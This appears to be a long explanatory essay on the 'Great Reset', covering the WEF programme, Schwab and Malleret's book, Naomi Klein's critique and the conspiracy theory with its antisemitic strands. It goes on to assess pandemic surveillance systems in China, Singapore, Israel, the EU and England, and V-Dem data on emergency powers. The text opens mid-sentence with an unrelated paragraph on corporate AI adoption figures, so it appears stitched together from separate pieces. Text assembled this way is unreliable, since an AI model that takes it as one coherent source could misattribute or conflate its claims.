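McKinsey's 89% is so much higher partly because more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue, and because a company counts even if only one department uses AI. Among the organisations that use AI, 44% say they are scaling it across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. The gap between large and small companies is widening for AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. The share of large organisations that are scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller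 ones stayed at 22%.

AI use also varies by industry. By Yu and colleagues' measure, 62% of technology companies in the S&P 500 used AI in production or more deeply in 2025, compared with 23% of financial companies and 17% of the rest.

In late April 2026, 19.8% of American firms used AI, and 23.0% expected to be using it within six months. Such forecasts used to be too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. The forecasts have since become more accurate, and by the end of 2025 they slightly underestimated the increase. If the April forecast was also about right, between a fifth and a quarter of American firms were using AI by the end of October.

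## What the "Great Reset" is said to be

People use the phrase "Great Reset" for an alleged elite plot, but also for a published policy proposal, a prediction about the economy, and a complaint about big business. Assessing each of these requires different evidence.

| Meaning | Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme | Governments and companies should use the recovery to make capitalism fairer and greener | Governments adopted the proposals because the WEF made them | Governments ignored them or followed plans they already had |
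| The forecast | The pandemic will remake economies, whoever wishes it | Lasting changes well above the earlier trend | A return to the earlier trend |
| The corporate-power critique | Large firms and their allies used the crisis to gain influence, without a secret plan | Contracts, lobbying or new rules that gave firms lasting power | Firms lost influence, or gained it for reasons unrelated to the crisis |
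| The plot | An elite planned or exploited the pandemic to take away property and freedom | Documents or testimony that show who gave the orders and who followed them | Governments decided separately, for reasons they recorded at the time |

### The programme

The World Economic Forum (WEF) launched the Great Reset at an online meeting on 3 June 2020. According to the WEF's *The Great Reset* (2020), the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, announced it with Klaus Schwab, who founded the WEF and was its executive chairman at the time. The heads of the United Nations and the IMF also spoke. Other supporters at the launch included the chief executives of BP and Mastercard, the president of Microsoft, the head of the world's main trade union confederation and an adviser to China's central bank.

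The WEF chose the Great Reset as the theme of its next annual meeting, planned for January 2021 in Davos with online participants in more than 400 cities. It postponed the meeting several times because of the pandemic and then cancelled it.

Some of the programme's aims were older than the crisis. The Royal Family's *The Prince of Wales's Sustainable Markets Initiative launches #TheGreatReset* presents the programme as a product of a campaign for greener business that the prince started at Davos in January 2020.

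*Now is the time for a 'great reset'* (Schwab, 2020) divided the programme into three components. One was a "stakeholder economy", in which companies serve their workers, customers and communities as well as their shareholders. Schwab had promoted this idea since 1971. To create such an economy, governments would coordinate their tax and regulatory policies better. Depending on the country, they might also change wealth taxes, end fossil-fuel subsidies or rewrite the rules on trade, competition and intellectual property.

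Another component was investment in shared goals such as equality and sustainability. Governments were about to spend enormous sums, and the European Commission alone had proposed a €750 billion recovery fund. Schwab wanted this money, along with private investment and pension funds, used to build a new system rather than repair the old one. His examples were green infrastructure in cities and incentives for companies to improve their environmental and social record.

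The remaining component was to use the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the public good. Schwab uses this term for the current wave of technologies, including AI, robotics and biotechnology. He noted that companies and universities had worked together on vaccines, infection tracing and telemedicine, and asked what similar efforts could achieve in other areas. He gave this component one paragraph, although it is the only one directly about technology.

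Schwab's language was much more sweeping than his proposals. He wrote that every country "must participate" and every industry "must be transformed", but the WEF cannot pass laws or impose taxes. Gallagher and O'Connor (2024) point out in *The 'Great Reset'*, an explainer for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, that the programme contained no specific measures for reaching its goals. In their view, this vagueness let people read almost anything into it.

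### The forecast

Six weeks after the launch, Schwab and Thierry Malleret, an economist who writes a newsletter for investors, published *COVID-19: The Great Reset* (2020). They argued that the pandemic would speed up changes already under way, including automation, the growing power of technology companies and a partial retreat from globalisation.

It is less clear whether *COVID-19: The Great Reset* predicts these changes or recommends them. Its introduction says that it offers no recommendations, but its conclusion calls the Great Reset "an absolute necessity". The World Economic Forum's press release, *Klaus Schwab and Thierry Malleret Release 'COVID-19: The Great Reset'* (2020), is also ambiguous. It describes the book as "chiefly explanatory" but says that Schwab and Malleret "advocate" a reset.

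Part of the confusion arises because Schwab and Malleret use the term in two senses. In the chapter on business, they use it to mean changes that companies will have to face, but in the conclusion they use it to mean a choice that societies might fail to make, and describe it as "far from a done deal". A reader who combines the two senses can easily conclude that Schwab and Malleret were announcing changes they had already arranged.

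#### Automation

Schwab and Malleret mostly made gloomy predictions about automation. They expected the recession to sharply increase the replacement of workers by machines, with low-paid workers in routine jobs hit hardest. They predicted that chatbots and similar software, which call centres were already introducing, would soon eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, and possibly millions. They also cited a 2016 estimate by two Oxford academics that machines could take over up to 86% of restaurant jobs, 75% of retail jobs and 59% of entertainment jobs by 2035, and thought fear of infection would speed this up.

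They did not welcome the job losses. In poorer countries with many young people, they warned, automation could produce a "demographic nightmare". But they also called automation for the sake of hygiene a necessity in restaurants, shops and entertainment, which is closer to an endorsement. (In the United States, low-paid employment had recovered by early 2022.)

#### Remote work

They hedged on remote work. They wrote that it was unlikely to retreat after the lockdowns, but later wondered whether the idea of it becoming the norm was "too far-fetched". They then gave evidence that it could become the norm, such as Twitter's promise in May 2020 that many employees could work from home permanently. If remote work did take hold, they expected office and house prices in expensive cities to fall for a long time.

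Because a forecast this flexible would fit many outcomes, the large rise in remote work since 2019 is only weak evidence that Schwab and Malleret foresaw it, and no evidence that they caused it.

#### Surveillance and government

Schwab and Malleret supported some digital surveillance but warned about where it could lead. They considered contact tracing (identifying people who may have caught the virus from an infected person) essential until there was a vaccine or treatment. They noted that voluntary tracing apps protect privacy better but work only if enough people join. They also expected employers to monitor staff more closely and justify this on health grounds.

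They warned that such tools might outlast the emergency, as many security measures did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari at length on a hypothetical government that makes every citizen wear a bracelet to record their temperature and heart rate. They concluded that surveillance technology was here to stay, but that leaders and citizens could control it "without sacrificing our individual and collective values and freedoms".

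Short quotations can therefore mislead in either direction. Schwab and Malleret wrote that the pandemic "could open an era of active health surveillance" directly before Harari's warning. Quoted without that warning, the phrase sounds like a promise.

They also called for better "global governance", by which they meant cooperation between countries on shared problems, though the phrase can sound like world government. They wrote that global governance would be toothless unless national governments took part. They also complained that "nobody is really in charge", which suggests they did not think they were in charge themselves.

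Schwab and Malleret did expect national governments to become more powerful. In June, Schwab had written that the programme did not imply "an ideological push" for bigger government, but in the book he and Malleret predicted higher taxes, more regulation and, in some countries, nationalisation, and they seemed to approve of much of it. Critics who see the Great Reset as a case for a larger state have some support in the text.

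### The corporate-power critique

*The Great Reset Conspiracy Smoothie*, by the Canadian writer Naomi Klein, is the best-known left-wing criticism of the programme. It appeared in The Intercept in December 2020. Klein had earlier coined the term "shock doctrine" for the way elites use disasters to push through policies that enrich the wealthy and restrict democratic freedoms. She thought elites were doing this during the pandemic, but that the WEF's programme was a subtler case.

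Klein describes the Great Reset as old material under a new name. The WEF has given its annual meeting a grand theme since 2003, including "Rethink, Redesign, Rebuild" in 2010 and "The Great Transformation" in 2012. Klein argues that such themes create the impression that the winners of the present system are about to reform it voluntarily, so governments feel less pressure to regulate, tax or break up large companies. As evidence, she points to partners such as BP and Mastercard, which would be unlikely to support a programme that seriously threatened their business.

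Klein infers this motive from who took part and cites no document that states it. Schwab's essay also does not fully fit the motive, because he mentioned wealth taxes and new competition rules, which large companies might want to avoid. But he did not commit anyone to these measures, writing only that reforms "may include" them.

Her examples of the shock doctrine are more concrete. In Alberta, Premier Jason Kenney laid off 20,000 education workers, supposedly to cover the cost of the pandemic, while giving $7 billion in public support to an oil pipeline. Kenney made these decisions in public, so one can criticise them without believing in a secret plan. Months later, he denounced the Great Reset as an attempt to exploit the crisis for political ends.

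Klein also accused the WEF of a "reckless push toward more automation" and of making mass surveillance seem normal. The book only partly supports these charges, because Schwab and Malleret predicted automation more than they promoted it and warned at length about surveillance.

Similar criticism of the WEF began well before the pandemic. In 2016 the Transnational Institute, a left-wing research group, argued that the WEF wanted self-selected "stakeholders" to make decisions that belong to elected governments. This objection would apply even if every stakeholder had good intentions.

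### The plot

People who believe in the plot say Schwab and the WEF orchestrated lockdowns and other health measures for hidden purposes. Some think the WEF also planned the pandemic, some think it exploited a real outbreak, and others think there was no dangerous virus.

They also disagree about the purpose. In an essay for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, the American author Michael Rectenwald summarises a common right-wing version. In it, a global elite uses COVID-19 and climate change as pretexts to set up a socialist world government, abolish most people's property rights and end national sovereignty. In many versions, digital identity is the means of control and vaccination is the way to enrol people. In left-wing versions, as Klein describes them, the result is a dictatorship of drug and technology companies. These goals conflict, so evidence for one is often evidence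 against another. Klein points out that the socialist version would require BP to help put itself out of business.

Believers often cite Event 201, an October 2019 exercise that simulated a coronavirus pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran it with the WEF and the Gates Foundation, only two months before COVID-19 became international news. The organisers based their imaginary virus largely on SARS, a coronavirus that had caused an international outbreak in 2003, so they did not need to know about COVID-19 to choose a coronavirus.

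Some versions are openly antisemitic. Gallagher and O'Connor found white supremacists online putting three brackets around Schwab's name, a code they use to mark people as Jewish or as agents of a Jewish conspiracy. Others shared an image falsely showing Schwab as a descendant of the Rothschilds, the Jewish banking family at the centre of much older conspiracy theories. Many people who repeat the claim do not mention Jews, but its story of a small, rich, international group secretly controlling governments closely resembles those older theories, which makes it easy to combine with them.

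#### The case that the Great Reset is real

Rectenwald argues that publications by the WEF and its partners show that the Great Reset is real. The best version of the argument does not depend on a secret meeting.

The Great Reset is said to begin with large investors, who can press companies to serve stakeholders, as the WEF wants. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager and a WEF partner, wrote to chief executives in 2021 that money was moving towards companies better prepared for climate risk, and that this would affect every company's share price. Rectenwald calls the letter an implicit threat. A company with a poor environmental and social rating may find it harder to raise money, even though no law penalises it.

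In June 2019, before the pandemic, the WEF signed a partnership with the United Nations to advance the UN's development goals. Rectenwald argues that such arrangements give companies a share in public decisions and let governments act through companies that do not answer to voters. The same companies hold the data and technology needed to monitor people.

Finally, the pandemic strengthened the companies that were already the largest. Lockdowns closed many small businesses, while Amazon made $5.2 billion in the second quarter of 2020, then its highest quarterly profit. On this view, it matters little whether anyone calls this a conspiracy, because powerful organisations had a published agenda and the means to advance it, and events went the way they wanted.

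Much of this overlaps with Klein's criticism, but Klein wants governments to regulate and tax large companies, while Rectenwald wants a free market and regards the alliance of companies and government as "corporate socialism".

The weakest step in Rectenwald's argument is inferring intent from who benefited. He writes that lockdowns "just so happen to have accomplished" what the WEF and its collaborators apparently wanted. But Amazon would have gained from closed shops regardless of what anyone intended. He also lists immigration, inflation, supply shortages and vaccine mandates as parts of a "coordinated attack on the majority", without showing who coordinated them. His argument then becomes a version of the claim that there was a plot, and needs the same evidence.

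He also quotes some passages without their context. He suggests that a sentence about "profitable opportunities at a time of distress" may reveal the overall plan. In the book, Schwab and Malleret use that sentence to introduce technology, health and wellness, the industries they thought had coped best with the pandemic.

### "You'll own nothing"

The slogan "You'll own nothing. And you'll be happy" is the most widely quoted evidence for the claim that the WEF wants to abolish private property. It goes back to a short essay from November 2016, more than three years before the pandemic. In *Welcome to 2030*, Ida Auken (2016) imagined a city whose residents own no cars, houses, appliances or clothes because every product has become a service. Auken was a member of the Danish parliament and belonged to a WEF group that made predictions.

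The essay's narrator likes this life but has doubts about it. The full title includes the words "have no privacy", and near the end the narrator says they know that everything they do is recorded, adding, "I just hope that nobody will use it against me." The narrator still concludes that it is a good life and much better than the path the world had been on.

Auken later explained that the essay was a scenario, not her idea of utopia. EDRi, a European digital-rights group, had reported before the pandemic that she wrote it to start a debate, so this was not simply an excuse she invented once the slogan became notorious. EDRi found the essay useful for that purpose, and asked whether democracy could survive if a few companies knew so much about everyone. Still, the narrator's verdict is cheerful, so it is understandable that some readers took the essay as approval.

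The WEF made the misunderstanding worse by reducing Auken's essay to the slogan in a promotional video of predictions for 2030. The video turned an invented person's mixed feelings about owning nothing into a prediction addressed to the viewer, and it did not mention privacy. Adrian Monck, a WEF managing director, later said the organisation had taken the essay off its website because of abuse and threats against Auken.

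The slogan was not part of the 2020 programme. Schwab's three components include possible changes to wealth taxes, but nothing about ending private ownership. People have since used the slogan to criticise companies that rent out or license what they used to sell. In November 2026, for instance, critics used it against Sony over its decision to stop selling games on discs.

### How the plot version spread

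The first video to call the programme a "New World Order power grab" appeared on BitChute, a lightly moderated video site, four days after the launch. Gallagher and O'Connor report that it eventually drew more than 100,000 views. Later in June, Fox News published an article from the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science. The article described the programme as a socialist attempt to destroy the global capitalist economy.

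The claim reached a much larger audience that autumn because of a speech by Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. *The Great Reset and the Cultural Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory* (Christensen and Au, 2023) quotes him telling a UN conference in September that the pandemic had "provided an opportunity for a reset". He meant a chance to speed up existing efforts against poverty, inequality and climate change. When the speech went viral in November, many people online took it as proof that he was part of a global plan.

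Politicians and broadcasters then spread the claim further. Pierre Poilievre, a Canadian opposition politician, started a petition to "Stop the Great Reset", and the American presenters Tucker Carlson and Laura Ingraham covered the claim on Fox News. In the Netherlands, the party leader Thierry Baudet posted about it on Facebook in January 2021, and the ISD found that discussion of it there rose by 94% immediately afterwards.

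Between June 2020 and January 2023, the ISD counted more than 260,000 posts about the Great Reset on public Facebook pages and groups. By March 2024, TikTok videos with the Great Reset hashtag had 245 million views. These figures measure attention to the claim rather than belief in it, since they would include posts that mocked it and viewers who rejected it.

#### What people shared

To study what people were sharing, Christensen and Au collected about 16,000 tweets with the hashtag #StopTheGreatReset from November 2020 to February 2021, then selected 414 that linked to different articles, videos or images. Few of the tweets were popular, but some of the linked videos had more than 100,000 views.

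They found no single story. People used the Great Reset to explain local worries, such as cancelled Christmas events in Sydney or threats to energy jobs in Alberta. Three themes kept returning: distrust of public institutions, fear of global control over local life and resistance to authoritarian rule. Right-wing or libertarian arguments appeared 355 times and left-wing ones 163 times, with some items containing both. (Christensen and Au describe this as a ratio of just over three to one, but their figures give about two to one.)

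They conclude that the plot appealed to people partly because it made sense of a frightening and confusing crisis. It replaced an invisible virus with identifiable enemies whom ordinary people could resist. This is plausible, but they analysed the material and did not interview the people who shared it. The sample also covers only English-language material shared under a hashtag created by opponents of the programme, so it cannot show what the wider public thought.

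#### How many people believe it

The surveys that Christensen and Au cite cover pandemic conspiracy theories in general. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of respondents had heard at least one such theory, and 36% of those, or about a quarter of all respondents, thought it was probably true. A 2021 survey for Elections Canada found that 40% of Canadians agreed that a small group secretly manipulates world events and caused some major ones, including the pandemic.

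Neither figure estimates how many people believe in the Great Reset plot. A person could agree with the Canadian statement without ever having heard of Schwab or the WEF, or reject it while thinking that the WEF exploited a natural outbreak.

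## Whether the changes were authoritarian or technocratic

People who repeat the Great Reset claim often call pandemic measures both authoritarian and technocratic, but these are different faults. Power is authoritarian when no law, court, parliament or election effectively limits the people who hold it. A decision is technocratic when experts or technical bodies make it instead of elected politicians.

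Tanzania's response was authoritarian, but it was not technocratic, because the president, John Magufuli, ignored the experts. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) reports that he denied there was a problem while his government shut news outlets, jailed journalists and withheld vital information from the WHO. Sweden's response came closer to being technocratic without being authoritarian. Ministers mostly followed the advice of its Public Health Agency, and the country kept shops, restaurants and most schools open when its neighbours closed them.

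| | Elected politicians or private people decide | Experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| **No effective limits** | Tanzania's jailing of journalists | An imaginary health agency that can close any business for ever, with no appeal |
| **Effective limits** | A firm buys video-call software | Sweden's reliance on its health agency |

Most of the digital adoption since 2020 was voluntary, like a firm's decision to buy software. Governments ordered offices to close in 2020, so the first weeks of remote work were not a free choice. But employers and staff chose to keep hybrid work for years after those orders ended.

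Measures that governments imposed need closer inspection, and five questions help.

| Test | Sign of an effective limit | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law that describes this power | A vague clause written for something else |
| Time limit | An end date, after which parliament must vote again | The measure runs until the government ends it |
| Courts and parliament | They have changed or stopped the measure | They cannot review it, or the government ignores them |
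| Purpose limit on data | A law forbids other uses and punishes misuse | A minister's promise |
| Who can overrule the experts | Elected politicians, who explain their reasons | Nobody |

The first four tests concern authoritarian power, and the last concerns technocracy. A formal limit has little effect until somebody uses it, so the best evidence is what happened when a measure went wrong.

### Five digital systems

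| System | Limits on its use | Who enforced them | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's health codes | Provincial rules | Communist Party discipline bodies | Mostly dropped in December 2022 |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | A promise, then a law from February 2021 | Public protest, then parliament | Closed in January 2024 |
| Israel's phone tracking | A vague clause, then temporary laws | The Supreme Court | Sharply restricted in March 2021 |
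| The EU's COVID certificate | A detailed law with an end date | Parliament and national governments | Expired in June 2023 |
| Apple and Google's exposure system | The companies' terms, plus national law | The companies | National apps closed, England and Wales's in April 2023 |

#### China's health codes

A health code was a coloured QR code on a person's phone. Local systems assigned the colour based on travel, contacts and test results. Green let the holder into trains, shops and offices, while red meant quarantine. The early versions ran inside the payment app Alipay and the messaging app WeChat, so almost everyone already had the software.

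In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the codes to stop a protest. Several small rural banks had blocked withdrawals, and depositors who set out for the city to demand their money found that their codes had turned red. Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that more than 1,000 people were affected, while Reuters reports thousands in *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022).

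The authorities punished five officials that June. According to Sixth Tone, two of them had ordered the red codes "without authorization", and the three who carried out the order included the head of the city's "stability maintenance" department and an employee of its big-data bureau. Officials, rather than doctors, had used a medical power on healthy people for a political purpose.

Cao's *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (2022) points out that Henan did have rules on managing the codes, and that investigators threatened to punish anyone who broke them. But the investigators were disciplinary bodies, which answer to the Communist Party, and the problem continued after the punishments. Three weeks later, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors' codes had turned red. Many turned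 green again as soon as the depositors called a city hotline, which would not happen if the codes reflected a real infection risk.

The central government stopped requiring the codes in most public places in December 2022, when it gave up zero-COVID. It made this change by executive decision, much as it had introduced the codes.

#### Singapore's TraceTogether

TraceTogether used Bluetooth on a phone or a small token to record which other users a person had been near. It started in March 2020 as a voluntary app and later became a condition of entry to many shops and workplaces. In June 2020 the responsible minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

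That was wrong. In January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand almost any record. Balakrishnan said he "had not thought of" the code when he made the promise, and Mothership (2021) reports that the government admitted its error within days. This looks more like carelessness than a plan, but either way users had handed over records on a condition that did not bind the police.

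After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime. According to Smart Nation's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, the categories include murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, and the law overrides other legislation and requires the data to be deleted after the pandemic. Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021) reports that the opposition Workers' Party backed the bill as an improvement but would have preferred no police use at all, while the Progress Singapore Party, also in opposition, voted against it.

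Police had asked for the data once, over a murder in May 2020. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told parliament that the police learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. So the government damaged trust in a health measure for a power that had not yet helped solve a crime. Tan defended the power by describing a hypothetical terrorist attack, after which records of who had met whom might prevent another.

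The system closed on 5 January 2024. By 1 February officials had deleted all its data except the records in that murder case, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Police will keep those records indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

Deleting TraceTogether's data made the programme harder to evaluate. In 2026, a member of parliament asked how many cases it had found that ordinary tracing would have missed. Singapore's Ministry of Health replied, in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026), that it no longer had the detailed data. It could give the cost, about S$180 million, and an estimate of 600,000 quarantine orders, but not how many of those orders resulted from the app. The ministry still credits the programme with a significant effect. Nobody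 can now check that claim, although officials could have published anonymous totals before erasing the records.

#### Israel's phone tracking

In March 2020 Israel's government told the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, to trace infections with technology meant for finding militants. The agency reconstructed where a patient's phone had been over the previous 14 days and looked for phones that had been close to it for more than 15 minutes. Their owners received a text message ordering them into quarantine. The tracking didn't require people to install anything, and they could not opt out.

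The legal basis was a clause that let the government give the agency extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests". Israel's Supreme Court, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), accepted this basis in April, but only for the first weeks. Chief Justice Esther Hayut reasoned that there had been no time to pass a law in March, and that this justification weakened with every extension. Tracking after the end of April would require a temporary law passed by parliament. Journalists who caught the virus could refuse tracking to protect their sources.

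Parliament also constrained the government. A separate scheme let police check phone locations to catch people who broke quarantine. The government introduced a bill to continue the scheme, but dropped it after several committee debates and let the police power lapse.

The Shin Bet programme lasted longer, under temporary legislation, but became less useful. According to Lincoln Daily News, surveillance alone had found 7% of Israel's detected cases by December 2020, and human investigators had found the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* reports that use of the tool had fallen from 40–60% of the time to 10% because ordinary tracing had improved.

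On 1 March 2021 the court intervened again, ruling that from 14 March the state could track only patients who refused to cooperate with investigators, Ynet reports. The judges wrote that after so long the practice was no longer "an unusual and short-term event". Michigan Public (2021) quotes one of them, Isaac Amit, calling Israel the only Western democracy to have used its secret service in this way. The deputy health minister called the ruling a crime against Israelis' health, but the government obeyed it. When the Omicron variant appeared in late November 2021, ministers revived the tracking for a few days, then let it lapse.

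Israel's system was the most intrusive of those in the democracies. It was not fully authoritarian, since a court restricted it after it had run for almost a year, and it was not technocratic, since elected ministers chose it. The Jerusalem Post describes Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, as its main supporter.

#### Europe's COVID certificate

The EU's certificate was a QR code, on a phone or on paper, that proved vaccination, recovery or a negative COVID-19 test. *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021) created it to make travel between member states easier. The regulation passes most of the tests by design. The European Parliament and national governments adopted it jointly, and it was to apply for 12 months.

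The EU certificate's technical design helped limit it to its intended purpose. A health authority signed each certificate with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm the signature offline. A border guard could therefore check a traveller without telling the issuer, so the check created no record of the person's movements. The law also barred border authorities and airlines from keeping the data, and gave no legal basis for a central EU database.

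Experts had a defined share of power. Countries that accepted proof of vaccination had to accept every vaccine authorised through the EU's central procedure, which relies on the European Medicines Agency, and could choose to accept others. The European Commission could change the data fields, but Parliament or the member states could veto a change within two months or take the power away.

National governments' use of the code is harder to classify. The regulation left domestic use to national law, and from the summer of 2021 France, Italy and Germany required certificates at restaurants, bars and other venues, and later at many workplaces. A tool for lifting travel restrictions had become a way to pressure people who did not want a vaccine. President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged this in January 2022, when he said he wanted to "piss off" the unvaccinated. However, France's parliament had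 voted for the pass, and the country's Constitutional Council had reviewed it.

The pressure seems to have worked. Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, estimated how many people would have taken a first dose without it. They used a model of how new products spread, in which some people act on their own and others copy those who already have:

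new vaccinations = (*p* + *q* × *share vaccinated*) × *people still willing but unvaccinated*

Here *p* measures independent decisions and *q* measures imitation. Fitting the curve to the months before each announcement and extending it gives the counterfactual.

| | First dose by end of 2021 | Without certificates | Difference | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 points | 3,979 |
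| Italy | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 points | 1,331 |
| Germany | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points | 1,133 |

The German estimate for deaths is too uncertain to rule out zero. The model also assumes that nothing else changed people's minds, although the Delta variant was spreading that summer. A comparison with countries that had no certificates gave similar results until the end of September, after which too few such countries remained to compare. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of this research, found fairly consistent evidence of higher uptake, though the studies it describes could not prove what caused it.

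Both sides of the ethical argument can use these numbers, so they do not settle it. Defenders say the rule saved several thousand lives and that many people could meet it with a test instead. Critics see the 13-point rise as the share of people who agreed to a medical procedure so that they could sit in a café.

The EU extended the regulation once and let it expire on 30 June 2023, after countries had issued more than 2.3 billion certificates. According to the European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate*, the WHO took over the technology the next day for a voluntary network that lets countries check each other's health documents. The WHO has no access to the personal data.

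#### Apple and Google's exposure system

Apple and Google designed their system so that no government would learn who had met whom. Each phone broadcasts random codes by Bluetooth, changes them every few minutes, and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. A user who tests positive can upload their recent codes. Other phones download these codes and compare them with the ones they have stored, so the matching happens on each phone, not on a central server.

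The app for England and Wales, launched on 24 September 2020, used this system. Because the state did not know whom the app had warned, it could not punish anyone for ignoring an alert. That makes the app hard to describe as authoritarian, but it would still have been disproportionate if it had brought no benefit. A measure is proportionate only if its benefit justifies the intrusion and no milder measure would work as well.

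Chris Wymant and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021 the best-known estimate of how many cases the NHS COVID-19 app averted. They multiplied the number of alerts by the chance that a recipient was infected and by how far people cut their contacts, which gave about 284,000 cases averted in the first three months. They also compared neighbouring districts with different levels of app use, which gave about 594,000. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* gives the full range as 100,000 to 900,000, and reports that each extra 1% of uptake went with 0.8% to 2.3% fewer infections.

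*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, a later study, extended the first method to a full year and estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. The number of deaths averted could be as low as 4,600 or as high as 13,000, depending on how much people changed their behaviour after an alert.

The app led some people to isolate unnecessarily, and some of them lost income. Wymant and colleagues found that about 6% of those alerted later tested positive, or roughly 100,000 of the 1.7 million alerts sent in the early months. Most of the people who received the other 1.6 million or so alerts had probably not caught the virus. Even so, the app compares well with Israel's programme, since it probably saved thousands of lives without the state tracking anyone. It also weakens the argument that only compulsory surveillance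 could work at scale.

### Emergency powers in 144 countries

Digital systems were a small part of governments' response to the pandemic. Edgell and colleagues at V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, looked more broadly at emergency measures in 144 countries from March to December 2020. They scored the measures against the main international treaty on civil rights, which lets states suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary, temporary and non-discriminatory.

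They looked for seven kinds of violation. Research assistants answered 15 questions about each country, with written reasons and sources, and supervisors or regional experts checked the answers. Six kinds of violation score from 0 to 3 and the lack of a time limit scores from 0 to 2, so the maximum is 20:

index = sum of the seven scores ÷ 20

A country whose emergency law has no end date (2 points) and whose parliament can no longer check the government (3 points) would score 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, with no other violations. The average for 2020, using each country's worst quarter, was 0.20, and only 14 countries had no violations.

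| Violation | Countries in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on parliament | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

Dictatorships generally scored worse, but there was a lot of overlap. The United States appears in the table because President Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment, which was the opposite of deferring to experts.

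Restrictions on the press were the most common violation, but they are also the least reliable evidence about the pandemic. The coders often could not separate new restrictions from old ones, so they took the general state of media freedom into account. A country that had censored its newspapers for decades could score badly without adding any new restrictions.

The index also leaves out ordinary lockdowns, the measure people argue about most. It counts a lockdown as a violation only if it is indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. That is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but it does not address the objection that confining healthy people is wrong in itself.

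#### Violations and deaths

Governments often justified harsh measures as the price of saving lives. To test this, Edgell and colleagues estimated, in simplified form,

deaths this quarter = *a* × *deaths last quarter* + *β* × *index* + controls

with deaths per million on a logarithmic scale and controls for age, health and health care. If violations saved lives, *β* should be clearly negative. It was slightly negative, but chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about half the time.

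Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths, probably because they hid them. Abusive enforcement was associated with more deaths, perhaps because violence made people less willing to comply, or because police became violent where people were already disobeying. The data cover only three quarters, too short a period to prove that violations had no effect, but they show no benefit from jailing reporters or sidelining parliament. These results do not show that lockdowns failed, since the index mostly does not measure them.

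#### Whether governments gave the powers back

Violations declined in the following year. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found in *Pandemic Backsliding* that the average fell from 0.24 in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.18 a year later. The number of countries with no violations doubled from 17 to 34, and the number with major ones fell from 37 to 19.

Courts brought about some of the improvement. In Lesotho, the High Court ruled in April 2020 that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally, and parliament returned. Malawi's courts struck down a lockdown that had bypassed lawmakers. In El Salvador, courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions, but he defied them and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges.

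Most elections went ahead. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 between February 2020 and February 2022 and held twice as many on schedule. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that most states that gave formal notice that they were suspending treaty rights did not use the suspension to increase abuses. In countries where democracy was already eroding, though, the formal procedure did not always protect people.

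V-Dem's count stops in June 2021, when many countries still had emergency measures without an end date. The EU certificate later expired on schedule, but a time limit is weak protection if a government can declare a new emergency for another reason. In May 2022, days before its COVID emergency was due to end, Hungary's government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine and kept its power to rule by decree.

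#### A decline that began earlier

Democracy has declined around the world since 2020, but COVID did not start the decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores each country's liberal democracy from 0 to 1 and averages the scores in several ways.

| Average weighted by | Peak year | Score at peak | Fall by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2012 | 0.41 | 10% |
| Population | 2003 | 0.39 | 30% |
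| Size of economy | 2000 | 0.60 | over 36% |

The country average has been significantly below its 2012 peak since 2020, meaning that the drop had by then grown too large to attribute to measurement error. This timing does not by itself show that the pandemic caused the decline.

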